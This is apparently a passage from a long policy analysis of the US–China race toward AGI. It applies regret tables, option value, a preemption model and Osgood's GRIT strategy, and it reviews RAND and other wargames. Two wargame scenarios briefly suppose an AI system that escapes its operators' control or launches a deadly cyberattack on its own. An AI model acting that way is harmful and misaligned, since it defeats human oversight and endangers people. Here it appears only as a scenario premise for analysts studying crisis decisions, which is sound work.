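In the payoff model, these players disagree about the racing gain and the shared cost. Suppose two of them agree that arriving first is worth 100 and that the shared cost is 12. One thinks coming second is worth 20, which makes the racing gain 20. The other expects the loser to catch up quickly, so coming second is worth 80 and the racing gain is only 5. If racing and restraint are the only options, the first player minimizes maximum regret by racing and the second by holding back, even if they agree about what China wants.

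The link between belief and advice therefore matches the model's prediction, but the sessions do not establish which caused which. A player who already favoured confronting China may have been more inclined to believe in a lasting advantage. RAND could test this the way Friedman tested officials' overconfidence, by assigning briefings at random. Half the groups would be told that a lead in AGI lasts for years, and the other half that rivals catch up within months.

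The scenario also leaves open whether the rival seeks dominance or security. A rival seeking dominance would launch a $200 billion programme, but so would one seeking security if the progress of American companies alarmed it. A player who proposed an understanding with China was in effect betting that China sought security.

In the regret tables, the conditional strategy's detection lag ends when the government finds out that its rival is racing and responds. Two Moonshots separates the discovery from the response. The players learn of the Chinese programme at the start, but they still have to check whether its timetable is realistic, agree on a response and get it through the bureaucracy. If that took eight months of a 12-month contest, the lag would be two thirds of the contest even with perfect intelligence. With a shared cost of 12, the conditional strategy does worse than racing once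 the lag passes 0.6, or a little over seven months. A government that invests only in better spying might therefore leave most of the delay in place.

### Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency

In Cyber Surprise, American officials learn that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse software and repair its weaknesses. American agencies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications firms, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing, but the culprit could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

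RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the results, reports that players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. They also lacked reliable intelligence about what the system could do and how advanced comparable American models were.

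In this scenario, China's first visible step is to fix its own software, which a security seeker would do as readily as a dominance seeker. The fix also deprives the United States of valuable access, so a defensive improvement on one side can look like a threat to the other. In the earlier table that included sabotage, sabotage yielded 45 against a dominance seeker and 0 against a security seeker. If those are the only two possibilities, sabotage has a higher expected value than the conditional strategy only when the chance that China is a dominance seeker exceeds about 74 per cent. Players who expect to lose their access within days have a reason to attack while they are still far less certain than that.

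Robot Insurgency starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players do not know who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report that players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and require a forceful response, which would also deter China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. In the second turn, players learn that AI was responsible.

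A government that had already retaliated against China would then need China's help. The players considered retaliating and seeking help mutually exclusive, which makes the choice harder than in the regret tables, where the government can hold back while it checks on the rival. In a fast-moving attack, a government that holds back may lose its chance to stop the damage.

### Breakwater and beliefs about timing

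Breakwater, the RAND game on instability in the US–China rivalry, models a competition in which one or both countries might attack parts of the other's AI industry, with cyber weapons or military force, to get ahead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. Its designers want to know when competitors would attack, what makes the competition more or less stable, and how beliefs about the speed and course of AI development affect the risks that players take.

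In an April 2026 overview, RAND presented the lessons of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. These are too preliminary to show whether leaders who expect AGI soon take more risks, but there are theoretical reasons to think they might.

The repeated version of the payoff model gives one such reason. In the earlier example, with a racing gain of 20 and a shared cost of 12, a country held back because it saw only a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving during the one round when it would lead alone. If it believes the chance is 70 per cent and nothing else changes, it expects to gain 14 and lose 12, so it races.

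RAND's researchers find something similar in their model of mutual restraint. A state that would share in a catastrophe has some reason not to cheat, but only detection and punishment deter it from cheating purely to reach AGI first, and both deter less as AGI approaches. The researchers therefore suggest agreements that make what a country gets after AGI arrives depend on how it behaved beforehand.

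Expected timing is only part of the incentive to attack. A separate RAND analysis, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, concludes that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. A leader who expects AGI next year but thinks everyone will have it the year after has much less reason to start a war. And if the rival is already very close to AGI, an attack may come too late to matter.

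### Intelligence Rising

All the players in a Principals Committee session are on the same side, and the scenario sets the rival's actions. Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, has competing teams. Players play government leaders and company executives, and use cards and dice to simulate the development of advanced AI (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025).

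The people who run the game looked for patterns in 43 games, which took almost 200 hours over four years. Races between technology companies were common, cyber espionage was widespread, and teams found cooperation difficult. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, leaving power divided among them.

That last pattern casts doubt on the payoff model's assumption that exactly one country arrives first. The racing gain in the model depends on how much better it is to arrive first than second. If two countries arrive together, racing alone brings a smaller advantage, or perhaps none, while the shared cost remains. A government that thinks a tie is likely should use a lower racing gain, which would favour restraint.

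The designers decided how fast AI advances in the game, what a lead is worth and how often things go wrong, and a game that rewards speed will produce races. Axios's report that the project "validates" growing alarm about reckless competition is therefore too strong. The players' difficulty in cooperating is more informative, because they could talk across a table and did not face the secrecy and domestic politics that governments do.

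### What the games are evidence of

Games are useful for revealing gaps in a plan. An analyst who listed only racing, restraint and sabotage might learn from Cyber Surprise that officials would also consider stealing the rival's model. Adding that option can change the recommendation, because minimax regret is sensitive to the list of options. Games also expose missing information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

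Counting outcomes is much less useful. If all six groups in a scenario chose to attack, and they were a random sample of such groups, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with only 61 per cent of all such groups attacking. The sample size is six even if each group has a dozen players, because people in a room influence one another. RAND's groups are not a random sample, because RAND invites people partly on the recommendation of other invitees. It also made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action between sessions, so the groups did not all face quite the same choice.

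Even a precise figure would describe only what such groups do once the invented crisis has begun, not how likely the crisis is or how likely a real cabinet would be to act the same way with lives at stake.

The evidence is weakest on how the rival would behave. In Two Moonshots, China has already decided to race. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions in which China exploits American anger about AI with a propaganda campaign and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Both scenarios fix these choices before play begins. Neither has an obvious place for a China that holds back, or would stop if the United States did, so players get little practice at recognising one.

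Members of two US House committees played a war game in 2026 in which an AI agent, trained on academic research and public information about American and Chinese cyber strategies, simulated the attacks. In a press release on EIN Presswire, Representative Michael McCaul concluded that it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". But the script assumed that China was already threatening Taiwan, so the game could show how well members coped with the simulated attacks, but not whether an American push for the lead would make such attacks more likely.

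CNAS recommends that American policymakers rehearse the circumstances in which they might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project and the means they might use. That framing encourages players to look for reasons to intervene, much as Team B's assignment encouraged its members to look for evidence of Soviet ambition. The organisers could instead have a second team play China and secretly assign it a goal of either dominance or security at the start of each session. They could then record how long the American team takes to recognise a dominance seeker and how often it mistakes a security seeker for one.

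Those two figures correspond to the detection lag and the false-alarm rate, for which the regret tables had to use assumed values. Estimates from a game would still depend on how well the second team imitated Chinese leaders, so the organisers would need people who have dealt with those leaders to play on that team.

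## The value of keeping the choice reversible

Learning a rival's aims sooner helps a government only if it can still change course. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". They developed the idea for decisions about wild land and new factories, and the same calculation applies to the choice between racing to build AI and holding back.

### The price of acting before the facts are in

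In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied the choice between preserving and developing land. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher sets out the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. In the first period the owner does not know how large the later benefits of preserving or developing will be, but learns this before the second.

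Analysts traditionally replaced the unknown benefits with their averages and picked whichever course looked better. Fisher admits that he did this too. The method undervalues preservation, because an owner who has preserved the land can look at the facts and then choose, while an owner who has developed it can't. If b₁ is the later benefit with development and b₀ the later benefit without it, then

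option value = E[ max(b₁, b₀) ] − max( E[b₁], E[b₀] )

where E means the average over the possible futures. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing before. The first can never be smaller, so option value is never negative. It doesn't require the owner to dislike risk.

Dixit and Pindyck made a related argument about firms in *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and would earn 100 this year. From next year it would earn either 150 or 50 a year for ever, with even odds, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now is worth 1,100 on average, a profit of 100, so the textbook rule is to build. But a firm that waits a year can build only if earnings rise. It makes a profit of 650 if they rise and nothing if they fall, an average of 325, which is worth about 295 today. Waiting is therefore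 worth about 195 more than building now. An irreversible investment is worth making early only if its expected profit is at least as large as the value of waiting for more information.

Fisher argues that the two approaches are formally equivalent, but the equivalence is exact only if waiting would be the better choice even without new information. In the factory example, waiting would not be better without new information, and the land formula gives about 205 instead of 195.

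Option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, according to the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis. Henry's "irreversibility effect" is that people who expect to learn more before their next decision should take a less irreversible position today. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for this effect in their subjects' choices.

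The value of keeping the choice reversible can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Some dangers of AI may likewise come to light only once many people use a system. This does not apply to a rival's aims, because a government learns little about them by committing to a race.

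### Option value in the regret table

Suppose the rival is equally likely to be a dominance seeker or a security seeker. The calculation needs some probability, and an even chance is easy to follow, but no evidence about any real rival supports it. With the payoffs from the first regret table, where the shared cost is 30, the results are:

| Option | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Average |
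|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to racing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Commit to restraint | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Hold back while learning | 25 | 58 | 41.5 |

The conditional strategy, holding back while learning, yields 6.5 more than the better of the two commitments. This difference is the value of keeping the choice open.

A government that learned the rival's type immediately and for free would get 30 or 60, an average of 45, so the information could be worth up to 10. The detection lag takes away 2.5 of this and the cost of checking takes away 1. A longer lag takes away more:

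| Detection lag L | Option value, shared cost 30 | Option value, shared cost 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Where the table shows zero, checking is worth no more than it costs, so the government loses nothing by committing without it. The option value is lower with a shared cost of 12 because the information is then worth at most 6 points instead of 10.

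The value of keeping the choice reversible also depends on how unsure the government is about whether it faces a dominance seeker. With a shared cost of 30 and a lag of 0.25, the value peaks at 8.2 when the chance of a dominance seeker is 60 per cent, the point at which racing and restraint do equally well. The conditional strategy is best when that chance is between about 12 and 85 per cent, and outside that range the value is zero.

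A government can estimate the value of flexibility without assigning probabilities. Adding the conditional strategy to racing and restraint cuts the smallest available maximum regret from 20 to 5. Under maximin, however, waiting has no value in the regret table, because racing is the best choice with or without the conditional strategy. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies maximin to irreversible decisions in general and reports results similar to the standard ones, though with important differences in size.

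### Which AI decisions a government can take back

Some orders are easy to cancel even though their effects are not:

| Decision | What the government can reverse | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it | It can withhold later models | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Holding back and losing a lead | It can start racing | The lost time, and any advantage that the rival has built on its lead |
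| Racing and provoking a rival | It can stop racing | The rival's new data centres, budgets and suspicions |
| Restricting chip exports | It can lift the restrictions | The chip industry that the rival built in response |
| Pausing a training run | It can resume from a saved copy | The months lost, and staff who have left |

Releasing a model's weights is probably the clearest example of an irreversible step. A training pause is among the easiest steps to reverse, as long as no rival gains ground in the meantime. Lifting export controls may not undo their effects, because a rival that has spent years learning to make its own chips is unlikely to stop when it can buy foreign ones again.

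Wide use of a system can also be hard to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that schools may be unable to give up language models once pupils use them, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

Holding back AI can have permanent effects, though people often cite irreversibility as a reason to slow it down. Environmental economists face the same difficulty. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for instance when the policy requires equipment with only one use.

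The regret table can show how much this matters. Suppose the government could begin by racing and stop if it learned that the rival was a security seeker. Suppose also that intelligence reports identify the rival's type after a quarter of the contest, however the government begins. (This is generous to racing, which hides the difference between the two types.) If the rival stops when the government does, racing first yields 30 against a dominance seeker and 50.5 against a security seeker, after the usual 2 points for checking. The averages under other assumptions are:

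| What the government can recover from | Hold back while learning | Race while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both a late start and a provoked race | 41.5 | 40.25 |
| Only a late start | 41.5 | 29 |
| Only a provoked race | 34 | 40.25 |
| Neither | 34 | 29 |

If the government can recover from either mistake, it hardly matters whether it starts by racing or holding back. If a provoked rival never calms down, the government should hold back first. If a provoked rival would calm down but the first quarter of the contest settles who wins, the government should race first. In the last row, committing to restraint yields 35, which is better than either holding back first or racing first. So the advice to keep options open favours restraint only if a provoked race is harder to reverse than a lost lead.

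A real security seeker might not stop when the government does, because its own companies and generals would by then have a stake in the programme.

### The preemption model

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that competition can make waiting worthless even for a government that would learn a great deal from it. In ordinary investment theory, a larger possible loss is a reason to wait longer, but Tan argues that it has no such effect in a race for AGI.

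His model has two countries, either of which can deploy AGI first. AGI is worth V if it is safe, and π is the chance that it is. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. The leader pays a cost I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels out when a country compares leading with following, so leading is better whenever V is above the preemption threshold:

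V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

A country that compared deployment with nothing happening at all would use the survival threshold, above which the leader expects to gain:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, a country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. For example, let π be 80 per cent, I be 8, D be 100 and S be zero. The preemption threshold is then 10 and the survival threshold is 35. If AGI is worth 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so each country would rather lead.

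Now let D rise to 400. The preemption threshold stays at 10, but the survival threshold climbs to 110. The leader expects −72 and the follower −80, so leading is still better by 8. A worse catastrophe has widened the range of values at which both countries race at an expected loss. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but his derivation supports the claim.)

He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. The catastrophe then counts only against striking first, so the more destructive a war would be, the higher the threshold for a first strike. In the AGI model, holding back protects nobody, because the other country goes ahead and the risk stays the same.

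The pressure grows if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, and both can do so at once. Suppose a country puts the chance of a safe result at 80 per cent if it leads and 70 per cent if the rival does. With D at 100, leading gains it another 10 points, more than the cost of deployment. It would then race to deploy an AGI it expected to be worth nothing, just to keep the rival from going first.

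### When waiting still has value

Tan assumes the rival will accelerate. He says that the RAND model behind the regret tables, by Abraham and colleagues, describes the stage before a race, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate, while his own model describes a race already under way. So if a country holds back in his model, its rival always deploys, as a dominance seeker would.

The catastrophe stops cancelling out if the rival would wait too. Suppose both countries hold off until the chance of a safe result reaches 95 per cent, and each then has an even chance of going first. If AGI is worth 20 and D is 100, each expects 0.5 from this plan, compared with −12 from deploying immediately. With D at 400, the figures are −14.5 and −72. Waiting together is now better by 57.5 instead of 12.5, so a worse catastrophe gives both countries a stronger reason to wait. (At −14.5 they should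 wait longer still.)

Such a plan can still fail. With D at 100, a country that deploys slightly early, when the chance of a safe result is 94 per cent, expects 4.8 instead of 0.5. A rival that foresees this has a reason to deploy even earlier, and if each keeps trying to deploy before the other, they can end up back in an immediate race. To prevent this, each side must be able to see the other preparing and respond in time, or the prize for going first must be smaller. Tan is right that a shared danger does not by itself make two countries hold back, even if both would prefer to.

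His result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example with D at 100, the range in which countries race at an expected loss disappears once the follower's share reaches about 42 per cent. Tan proposes a windfall clause, a treaty that would share the winnings. Easy copying could have a similar effect without a treaty.

Another assumption is that the danger is the same whichever country leads. If a rival under less pressure took more care, and its AGI therefore had a 90 per cent chance of being safe, following would yield −10 and leading −12. Holding back would then be better even if the rival were certain to deploy.

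Finally, the model does not calculate the value of the option to wait, which Tan leaves to later work. AGI's value fluctuates randomly in the model, as share prices do in financial models of options, but the fluctuations do not affect either threshold. Tan's claim that waiting is worth almost nothing follows from his assumptions about the rival.

Monitoring has mixed effects in his account. Early in the contest, a leader that can see its rival is far from ready has time to slow down and work on safety. Near the end, the country that is behind may learn from the same information that it is about to lose, and may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A shorter detection lag could therefore make restraint easier for years and then trigger a rush to deploy.

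### Gradual adoption and speed limits

A government can also keep some of its choices open by moving more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

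Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, the disaster has roughly a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent. An industry should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck, meaning unable to switch back when the disaster arrives. If half of the industries that have switched would be stuck, an industry should wait at the start if its loss from being stuck would be more than 100 times its yearly gain. After ten years, it should wait only if that loss would be more than about 240 times the gain. The best path is therefore to start with the industries where the harm would be smallest and speed up later.

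Faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If the government can't tax each industry separately, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

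In this model, society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries adopt the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by waiting and learning by doing. In that paper, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know more than its regulator.

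Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. If the firm scales up to the cap, the regulator gets what it wanted. If the firm stops short, it keeps the chance to avoid a danger it may learn about later, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this does not make society worse off. Of the policies that achieve the best guaranteed result, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

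Neither model includes a rival country, so their recommendations apply most directly when the rival is passive or will also slow down. Against a rival that seeks dominance, a cap on domestic companies gives up part of the gain from racing in every period that it slows them down, and a government would have to subtract that loss from the value of what it learns.

### Building the means of a halt before deciding on one

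Koh and Sanguanmoo describe restraint today as an option to halt tomorrow if the technology proves too dangerous. But a government has that option only if it can carry out a halt. It needs to know where the large data centres are and what they are running, have the legal power to stop them, and be able to confirm that its rival has stopped too. Tan's list of monitoring tools includes safety audits by independent inspectors and devices that track the use of AI chips. Fist and colleagues recommend work on verification, and RAND's model of restraint between AGI rivals gives a role to registers of computing power. A government could put all of these in place before deciding whether to halt.

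Preparations for a halt could be useful even to a government that is racing. Suppose it puts the shared cost at 3 but sees a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will show the cost to be 100, early enough to avoid the harm. If both countries kept racing after learning this, each would expect a payoff of −40. If both halted, each would expect 60. Suppose also that a halt has only a 50 per cent chance of working even with the preparations in place, because the rival has to agree. The ability to halt is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points. If the preparations take three years and the evidence arrives one year before the danger, a government that waits for the evidence before starting them gets none of those points.

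The same preparations would also shorten the delay between discovering a threat and responding to it.

Building the means to halt AI development carries risks. A government could use the power to shut down data centres against companies or critics it dislikes. An actor seeking dominance might encourage a public campaign for a halt that it did not intend to observe. A rival planning sabotage could use a register of data centres as a list of targets, which is another reason to prefer verification methods that conceal sensitive details.

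## Graduated reciprocal initiatives in 1963, in 1991 and in AI

A government that is already racing can keep its choice reversible by slowing down a little at a time and watching what its rival does. The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

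### Osgood's rules

Osgood thought that each side in the Cold War was waiting for the other to make concessions, while each side's threats provoked new ones. He proposed "an arms race in reverse", in which one side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for a treaty. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his ground rules.

The side that starts announces each step publicly before taking it and presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It invites the rival to respond but does not demand it, because a demand would turn the step into an opening offer in a negotiation, and each side would again wait for the other to act. An open invitation also lets the rival choose a response it can manage.

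Osgood wanted the steps to be as clear and easy to verify as possible, so that the rival would not have to trust the announcement. He also wanted them to vary in subject and place, and to be hard to predict before they were announced. The intention behind them had to be sincere, because he expected both allies and enemies to see through a pretence.

The government keeps its means of retaliation throughout. Wagner (1991) explains in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, a review of negotiation methods, that each step should be too small for the rival to exploit. If the rival answers with a step of its own, the government offers a larger one. If the rival tries to gain ground by force, the government resists just firmly enough to restore the earlier position. Osgood revised his conditions in 1980. According to Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, the revised list puts much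 more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

Osgood's last rule is to persist for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't respond at once or trouble breaks out elsewhere. This is the main difference between GRIT and tit-for-tat, in which a player copies whatever the other did last. Wagner describes the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which each player scored 3 points a move if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it scored nothing and the other scored 5. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they then take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a move instead of 3. A mistake at the start of a 200-move game therefore loses each of them about 100 points. Tit-for-tat won, but a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have done better if anyone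 had entered it.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

The usual example of GRIT began eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

| Date in 1963 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy says the United States will not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states do not | |
| 15 June | | Khrushchev announces a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
| 20 June | Signs an agreement on a "hotline" between the capitals | Signs the same agreement |
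| 5 August | Signs a treaty, with Britain, that bans all but underground nuclear tests | Signs the same treaty |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union | |
| 17 October | Supports a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Supports the same resolution |

Kennedy's first step, a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, followed Osgood's rules closely. He announced it in a speech, other countries could detect atmospheric tests, and he could resume testing if the Soviet Union did.

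The step also required little sacrifice. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), pointed out that the United States had just finished a large round of tests and would need at least a year to analyze the results. He thought that the Soviet Union would probably have phased out the bombers anyway and that the gestures mattered mainly for their psychological effect.

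The exchange slowed in the autumn because, according to Etzioni, public hopes were running too high, West Germany and other allies were objecting, and an election year was coming. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer initiatives, so Washington had to either answer them or spoil the new mood. Osgood's rules cover a rival that fails to respond or takes advantage, but they are less useful to a government whose rival responds faster than it wants.

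Kennedy probably was not following Osgood. Harvard's Belfer Center states that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, but owning a book is weak evidence of having read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the 1963 case is evidence about what one conciliatory step can start, but not about how well a government can carry out the whole method.

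The order of events also makes the speech look more powerful than it was. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Kennedy used it to announce that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the two governments had already arranged the talks. In April the Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a hotline. Both leaders had come close to nuclear war the previous October, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to want calmer relations with the West. The speech may well have helped. American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech* notes that Khrushchev received it warmly, and the treaty was signed less than two months later. The Soviet moves that look most like responses to the speech are the halt to bomber production and, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, an agreement to follow the American example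 by not testing in the atmosphere during the treaty negotiations.

The thaw did not stop the arms race, and both countries went on testing underground.

### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

The second case involved far more weapons and moved faster.

| Date | Who moved | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | Destroy all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take strategic bombers off alert |
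| 5 October 1991 | Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships, take bombers off alert, and stop nuclear tests for a year |
| January 1992 | Russian President Boris Yeltsin | Reaffirm Gorbachev's pledges for Russia and somewhat expand them |

Bidgood also counts the 1991 initiatives as GRIT, but they broke two of Osgood's rules, because the first step was very large and nobody could properly check the results. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* explains that the pledges were politically rather than legally binding and had no verification. In 2004 an American official said publicly that Russia did not seem to have kept all of its commitments. A treaty with inspections might have settled the question but would have taken years to negotiate.

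The size of the first step is easier to defend. Short-range weapons in Europe had been meant to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved in July. Bush therefore lost little security by giving up thousands of warheads, and lost security is what matters in a regret calculation.

Both sides had strong reasons to act whatever the other did. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Bush administration worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Gorbachev had the same worry, and little money to maintain the weapons. He responded to Bush's initiative within eight days, which suggests that he already wanted these cuts.

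It isn't clear which side moved first. The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, concludes that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. On that account, Gorbachev moved first and the United States was slow to respond.

In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in early 1987. Writers on GRIT focus on 1963 and 1991, when the other side responded, but estimating how often the method works requires counting the steps that went unanswered too.

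### Experiments and statistics

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because the researcher decides who moves first and what each strategy involves. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues ran several using the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against an opponent that followed one of four programmes. In the GRIT programme, the opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. In the competitive programme, it used announcements to deceive. In the other two, it either played tit-for-tat without any messages or cooperated half the time. GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, the opponent cooperated every time without announcements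 in all four programmes, and by the end GRIT no longer produced more cooperation than the others.

*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) reports a later experiment in which 87 people were first sorted into cooperators and competitors. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then either followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or cooperated every time for the next ten. Both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT, but neither did so to tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation.

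These results support combining a clear announcement with some retaliation, but they do not show how much each contributed. In the 1978 experiment the GRIT opponent sent messages and the tit-for-tat opponent did not, so the words may have mattered more than the pattern of moves. The samples were also small, with only eight groups and eight individuals facing each programme if Lindskold and Collins divided their players evenly. Laboratory players give up a few points by cooperating, while a government could lose its lead in a technology it considers decisive.

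Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) looks for reciprocity between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades of the Cold War. They used data sets that score reported events, such as a threat or a trade agreement, on a scale from conflict to cooperation. This gave them six series, one for each country's behaviour towards each of the other two. They then used vector autoregression to estimate how far each series depended on its own past and on the past of the others. They found that the powers tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, but that each country's policy also had a good deal of inertia.

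Inertia is one reason for Osgood's rule of persistence. Suppose two rival governments each return 30 per cent (an invented figure) of any friendly gesture a month later. If one makes a single gesture of size 10, its rival returns 3 the next month, the first government answers with about 1 the month after, and the exchange soon fades. If the first government instead repeats its gesture every month, it gets at least 3 back every month. A government that stops after one disappointing month has learned little about its rival.

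Statistics of this kind show that one government's cooperation tends to follow the other's, but not that it was a response. If a crisis frightens both governments and one changes its policy sooner, the slower one will seem to be reciprocating, which could easily have happened in 1963.

### Why a small step limits regret

Etzioni called his version of gradualism a "maximum gain, minimum regret" strategy, and the payoff model makes that phrase more precise. In the first regret table, the racing gain is 20 and the shared cost is 30. Suppose both countries are already racing, and gains and losses are proportional to how far each slows down. Full restraint against a dominance seeker then has a regret of 20, while slowing by one tenth has a regret of 2 if the other country doesn't slow down in return.

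However, GRIT has a small maximum regret only if the steps grow, because a step that small does little to reduce the regret from the opposite mistake. If the rival is a security seeker and matches the step, both countries gain 3, when mutual restraint would have gained them 30. A government that slows by a tenth and never goes further therefore has a regret of 27, barely better than racing.

Say the government slows by 10 per cent, then 20, 40 and 80, and then holds back completely, moving on each time the rival matches. If the rival does not match the first step, the government gives it as long again to answer and then returns to racing. The regrets depend on how long the rival takes to answer and the government to check:

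| Time for each answer, as a share of the contest | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Passive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two tenths | 0.8 | 15 | 5 |
| Three tenths | 1.2 | 21.3 | 7.1 |

In the first row, the largest regret is 7.5, compared with 20 for restraint and 30 for racing. The conditional strategy's is lower still, at 5, but that strategy starts from restraint, and a government that is already racing may not have that starting point available. With a shared cost of 12 and quick answers, GRIT's largest regret is 6, which is lower than the conditional strategy's 10. (These figures leave out the loss from checking. Adding the usual 2 points would not change either comparison.)

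GRIT loses its advantage when responses are slow. In the last row, most of the contest is over before either side has slowed much, and GRIT does worse than holding back at once. The first exchange took five days in 1963 and eight in 1991, but both involved orders that a leader could give alone. Inspectors may need months to work out whether a rival has slowed a secret AI programme, and a government that expects AGI within two years does not have time for many such exchanges.

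Wagner notes two further objections. In bargaining, greater generosity from one side sometimes makes the other less generous. And the political scientist William Zartman held that enemies negotiate when a stalemate hurts them both, so a step that makes the stalemate less painful may delay a settlement.

### Steps that a dominance seeker can copy

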